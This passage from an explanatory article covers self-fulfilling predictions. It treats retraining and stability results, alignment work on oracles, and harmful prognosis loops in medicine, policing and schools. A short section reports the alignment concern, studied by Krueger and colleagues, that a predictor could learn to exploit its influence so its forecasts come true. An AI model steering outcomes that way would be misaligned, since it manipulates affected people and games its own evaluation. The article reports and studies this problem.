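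With the contrary outcome, which is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, a developer who retrains on only the latest data alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 and is wrong by 1 every time. One who retrains on all the data so far forecasts the running average of past outcomes, like Armstrong's deluded oracle, and ends up hovering around one half. The outcomes are then half zeros and half ones, the average squared error is 0.25, and no fixed forecast would have done better on those same outcomes. The forecasts have stabilized, but each is still off by about a half.

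For a general convex loss, this approach can take on the order of a million deployments to reach an error of 0.001. A later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), describes a method that repeatedly cuts down the space of possible models and needs roughly d × log(1/error) deployments for a model with d parameters. With ten parameters, that is about 70 for the same error, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform may be able to launch only a few dozen new models a year. The saving disappears for models with millions of parameters, because the number of deployments grows with d. They also prove that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model, including when the ratio is exactly 1 and ordinary retraining can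 fail.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes instead that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For example, a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with high predictions more prominently. If the actual time is 10 minutes, reflecting the video's quality, plus 1.5 times the prediction, plain retraining from 0 gives predictions of 10, 25, 47.5 and so on without limit. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which divides each new fit by 1 + δ. With δ = 3, the predictions settle at 4 minutes.

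The prediction settles at 4 minutes, but people then watch for 16, so it is far from accurate. The prediction for a video with a quality of 20 minutes would settle at 8, so the site would still rank the two videos correctly if its influence is equally strong for both. With influence this strong, the only accurate prediction for the first video, and so the performatively stable point, is −20 minutes, since 10 + 1.5 × (−20) = −20. It makes no sense as a forecast, because watch time can't be negative.

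Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the influence. The predictions go from 0 to 2.5 and then to 3.44, so the second change is 0.375 times the first, and multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives an influence of 1.5. The calculation assumes that the reaction is linear and stays the same between rounds. If quality or influence drifts, the ratio no longer isolates the influence.

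### How the two literatures met

Perdomo and colleagues wrote their paper shortly after the Predict-O-Matic debate but don't seem to have drawn on it. The revised version of March 2021 lists 42 references, on subjects such as drifting data, applicants who game classifiers, predictive policing and the sociology of markets. None comes from AI alignment. The introduction uses the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", but the paper doesn't cite Merton, Simon, or Grunberg and Modigliani. Perdomo's 2025 paper discusses these older authors and takes its title from Grunberg and Modigliani's.

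Oesterheld and colleagues' 2023 paper on scoring rules joined the two fields. It cites both Perdomo's group and Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle paper for the idea that predictions can influence outcomes, and shows that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Papers on performative prediction have since cited alignment work too. Perdomo's 2025 paper cites Oesterheld and colleagues among the work on finding stable points, and the 2026 survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists Hudson's work on joint scoring rules.

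The main terms correspond as follows:

| Alignment debate | Performative prediction |
|---|---|
| Forecast p | Model parameters θ |
| Feedback function f | Distribution map D |
| Slope of f | Sensitivity ε, multiplied by β/γ |
| Self-confirming prediction, or fixed point | Performatively stable model |
| Forecast with the highest expected score, influence included | Performatively optimal model |
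| Announcing the last outcome as the next forecast | Repeated risk minimisation |
| A counterfactual oracle's answer | Model fitted to data from before any deployment |

Fixed points and stable models are exactly the same only if the model can give any probability. A credit score that must be a weighted sum of ten features can be stable, because it is the best such score on the data that results from its use, and still be wrong about many applicants.

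Machine-learning researchers mostly wanted to know whether retraining settles, how many deployments that takes, and how high the loss is once it does. The alignment writers mostly wanted to know which of several self-confirming outcomes a predictor would bring about, and whether people would want that outcome. Some of them also asked whether a system would learn to exploit its influence, which Krueger and colleagues tested. That question doesn't arise in the convergence theorems, because each refit treats the data as given.

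The fields also disagree about which kind of model to prefer. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, and want developers to anticipate a model's effects and minimise the performative risk directly. In 2025, Perdomo likewise concluded that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable predictions, because Armstrong and others had been trying to avoid an oracle that optimises its own influence.

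Which view is right depends on what the loss measures. Suppose the invented borrowers include a second group, 30% of whom would default at the lowest rate. As in the first group, each point in the forecast raises defaults by 0.6 points. Suppose also that the lender cares only about the squared error of its forecasts.

| Borrowers | Stable forecast | Defaults | Optimal forecast | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
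| 4% default at the lowest rate | 10% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| 30% default at the lowest rate | 75% | 75% | 100% | 90% |

For the safer group, the optimal model is better for everyone, since it keeps interest low and more than halves defaults. For the riskier group, it predicts certain default, and 90% default. The model makes both groups more predictable, and whether that helps them depends on whether their default rate started below or above 50%. Retraining to a stable model does neither group much good, but it has the advantage of not searching for ways to make borrowers more predictable.

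A lender could choose a loss that counts defaults instead of prediction errors. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that the loss determines whether a model is trained to forecast outcomes or to steer them, and that a developer normally has to choose it before training. If a school successfully helps its at-risk pupils, its warnings will look inaccurate, so a loss based on accuracy alone would penalise the success. They propose training a model to estimate each person's chance of a good outcome under each possible decision. Decision-makers can then apply any loss from a broad set without retraining. Bengio and colleagues' design similarly separates predicting what would happen after each forecast from choosing which forecast to publish.

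Kim and Perdomo prove that such models exist and that developers can train them with ordinary supervised learning. Their method covers yes-or-no outcomes and, like Perdomo's, assumes that decisions don't change people's features. It also needs data from randomly assigned decisions. The lender would therefore have to charge high interest to some borrowers who would have repaid at a lower rate.

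## Medical prognosis models whose forecasts come true

The credit simulation used real loan records, but the researchers invented the borrowers' reactions. Medicine is a better place to look for real harm, because doctors use survival forecasts to decide whom to treat. In small cell lung cancer, scores such as the Manchester score are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. If the treatment would have helped, some of these patients die for lack of it, and their deaths seem to confirm the forecast.

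### Better accuracy, worse survival

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) shows when a model can harm patients without its measured accuracy falling. The set-up has one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before the model is introduced, the hospital treats everybody or nobody. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold.

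"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" defines a model as harmful if some group of patients does worse once doctors use it than before, and as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks patients. For survival, it is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

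One example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because it has side effects, a hospital uses a model to predict survival and reserves radiotherapy for the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them worse forecasts and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 50 of the first group and 80 of the second survive. Doctors take the 50% survival rate as a reason to stop treating the first group, and survival in that group falls to 20%.

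| | Everyone treated | Model decides | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average squared error | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.16 |

Thirty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. The squared error doesn't change at first, because a forecast of 50% is off by a half whatever the outcome. The error falls when the hospital retrains the model and the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 20%.

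The original forecast of 50% is not self-confirming, since only 20% survive after doctors act on it. The retrained model's forecast of 20% is self-confirming, and the model is performatively stable. Whether a better fixed point exists depends on the threshold. If the hospital treated everyone with a forecast above 40%, a forecast of 50% would lead to treatment and come true. With a threshold of 60%, the only accurate forecast for these patients is 20%.

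Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe another hypothetical spiral. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives one type of transplant patient a 9% chance, so these patients don't get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then gives such patients 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out from its own records, because none of these patients receive it.

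Van Amsterdam's group used no patient data, so their paper shows that the harm is possible but not how often it happens. In their simulations of many combinations of treatment effects and baseline risks, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also prove that if a treatment helps every group and the hospital gives it only to patients with good forecasts, the AUC can't fall, whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

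### What a change in accuracy means

A model's AUC can fall because doctors use its predictions to prevent harm. In another invented example, 10 of 100 low-risk patients and 40 of 100 high-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors start giving the high-risk group a preventive drug, and heart attacks in that group fall to 15. The AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. If a hospital dropped the model because of its lower AUC and high-risk patients stopped getting the drug, 25 more of them would have heart attacks.

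In van Amsterdam and colleagues' set-up, treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so the direction of the AUC is informative if one knows what the hospital did before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
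| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that clinicians followed the earlier practice without exception, which is true of few hospitals. The researchers recommend the table only for judging afterwards whether a model did harm, when a hospital adopted the model without a proper evaluation.

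Calibration reveals more than AUC does. In the cancer example, the model forecast 50% survival, but 20% of patients survived. Researchers check calibration much less often than AUC, however, and retraining the model closes the gap without improving survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference to outcomes, so the model was no use for deciding on treatment.

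They recommend judging a model by what happens to patients. The best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers give only some caregivers access to the model and compare the two groups' patient outcomes. Hospitals can also track outcomes and treatment decisions over time, although other changes in the same period may affect the results. For models meant to guide treatment, they would replace the single forecast with separate forecasts of what would happen with and without treatment, much as Kim and Perdomo proposed for outcomes in general. This requires data from good trials, or records that include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

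Balcarcel and colleagues point out that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients or the treatments may have changed. They add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't cover how a model's forecasts affected treatment and later performance. US and European regulators expect monitoring after deployment, but according to van Amsterdam's group, the regulators' guidance is mostly about predictive performance.

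### Prognoses for coma patients

The closest real evidence concerns prognoses by doctors, not models. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors often withdraw life support if they expect no recovery. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that the patient then dies whether the prognosis was right or wrong, so nobody learns of a mistake. Researchers who count these deaths as poor outcomes may also overestimate the accuracy of the tests that led to them.

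Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients who died after a cardiac arrest might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery unclear. Most died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The rest died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors may have limited their treatment. Small panels drawn from 38 experts reviewed each case and estimated the chance that, with continued support, the patient would have woken and left hospital alive.

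At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), and every expert on the panel did in 227 (16%). For a chance of 10% or more, the counts fall to 203 and 18. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates, and nobody can check their answers. The study makes it likely that some of these prognoses caused the deaths they predicted, but it doesn't establish how many.

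Patients who stay on life support allow a more direct check. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors didn't withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. None of those 33 had shown two or more unfavourable results on the recommended tests within the first 14 days.

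Single early signs were less reliable. In the first week, 5 of the 29 patients who were tested and later did well had no pupil or corneal reflexes. By the second week, that was true of only 1 of 33. So a prognosis based on several tests seems mostly right, but withdrawing life support because of one early sign could have killed people who went on to recover. The study is small, and it left out the patients whose doctors withdrew support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, which makes self-fulfilling bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

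Evidence from stroke care suggests more harm. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* (Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues, 2021) reports that survival after brain haemorrhage improved markedly when one centre introduced a package of urgent care, and that a drop in early do-not-resuscitate orders accounted for the improvement. This suggests early pessimism had been causing deaths, though other changes could have contributed because patients were not randomly assigned.

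This doesn't show that a machine's forecast would have the same effect, because doctors may not act on it. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave clinicians written patient cases, some with a machine-learning prognosis. The prognosis made their forecasts more accurate but didn't change their key decisions about referring patients to palliative care or planning future care. This result fits Armstrong's view that real forecasts rarely change events much, although doctors may respond differently when a hospital's rules set a threshold for acting on a forecast.

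### Schools, police patrols and option prices

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that comes true because of how somebody used it. They include predictions that would have come true anyway by another route, such as a prognosis that leads doctors to withdraw life support from a coma patient who would have died even with it. Their main worry is that such predictions produce "errors without error signals", since people usually discover a bad forecasting method when its forecasts fail.

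They illustrate this with software that tells police where to expect crime. Suppose a bug makes its predictions random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots, where the officers record more crime, so the predictions look good. Another captain rotates which officers cover the hotspots and soon notices that the predictions are worthless. A third sends officers away from the hotspots and also sees the predictions fail. Only the first captain has no reason to look for the bug. If the software then learns from the first captain's records, it will send patrols back to the same places.

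Since 2011, many US cities have adopted software that predicts recorded crime. Because patrols affect what gets recorded, a forecast can come true even if the amount of crime doesn't change. The mechanism is plausible, but King and Mertens support it with reasoning and other critics' arguments, not with a comparison of similar areas with and without extra patrols. Their credit-scoring case, the same loop that Perdomo and colleagues described, also rests on argument.

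King and Mertens's school example has much stronger evidence. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the pupils of an elementary school an intelligence test and told teachers that it identified children about to make unusual progress. In fact, they had picked about 20% of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'. Because the choice was random, the difference can't come from anything the test had detected. King and Mertens cite a warning in a later review against overstating the size of such effects, so the experiment is better evidence that teachers' expectations can affect pupils' scores than of how large the effect is.

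Finance has a well-known story of this kind. The Black–Scholes formula of 1973 gives a theoretical value for an option, which is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a set price. Option prices reportedly moved closer to the formula's values after traders started using it. But the formula rests on an argument that traders could profit from any other price, so prices may have converged because the formula was roughly right.

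### Detecting a model's influence

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes testing whether predictions affect outcomes by assigning yes-or-no predictions at random before anyone trains or deploys a model. If outcomes differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain, the predictions are affecting them. Comparing people who received high and low forecasts from a model doesn't show this, because a good model separates people who would have had different outcomes anyway.

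They also derive how many people this takes. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, each group needs about

3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

people for a test at the usual 5% significance level. For the cancer patients, with survival rates of 50% and 20%, that is about 20 per group. For rates of 50% and 40% it is 190, and for 50% and 49% about 19,000. Even these figures are optimistic. The formula gives the size at which the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people.

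Gower-Winter and Krempl call the cases where the available sample is too small "regions of indistinguishability". They think it may be inappropriate to deploy a model if cost or ethics rules out a large enough test and no other method works. In medicine, ethics is the harder problem. About forty patients per group would probably settle the cancer question, but doctors would have to act on random forecasts and withhold treatment from one group. The method can also miss an influence that helps some people and harms others equally, because the average doesn't change.

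They know of no dataset built to study this kind of influence, so they tried the method on records from an online fashion shop that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected men's clicks (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect on women's (p = 0.87). The effect on men was so small that the method detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000 records. An item's position is also a poor substitute for a forecast, so the result is better evidence about the method than about real predictions.

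*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting when a model also changes which cases it receives. The method divides the range of a feature, such as income, into bands and gives everyone in a band the same prediction. It swaps the predictions at regular intervals and checks whether the number of cases in a band rises or falls in response. This separates the model's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. When there was no influence, the method raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. It also became less sensitive when the deployed model handled more of the cases. The tests used artificial data and real datasets to which the researchers had added an influence.

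Once a model is in use, a hospital can keep a hold-out group whose care doesn't depend on the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists this as one way to get unbiased data for retraining, but notes that it is difficult for models that predict readmission or death. The alternative is to correct for treatment. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. A clinician who sees a high risk may book a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission, which biases the model's measured accuracy unless the hospital adjusts for each patient's chance of getting the visit.

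*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses a sepsis warning system that forecasts the risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Under certain conditions, a hospital can check this forecast using only the patients who received standard care, without estimating anyone's chance of extra treatment. If those conditions don't hold, these patients may be the ones whose doctors had reason to doubt the warning.
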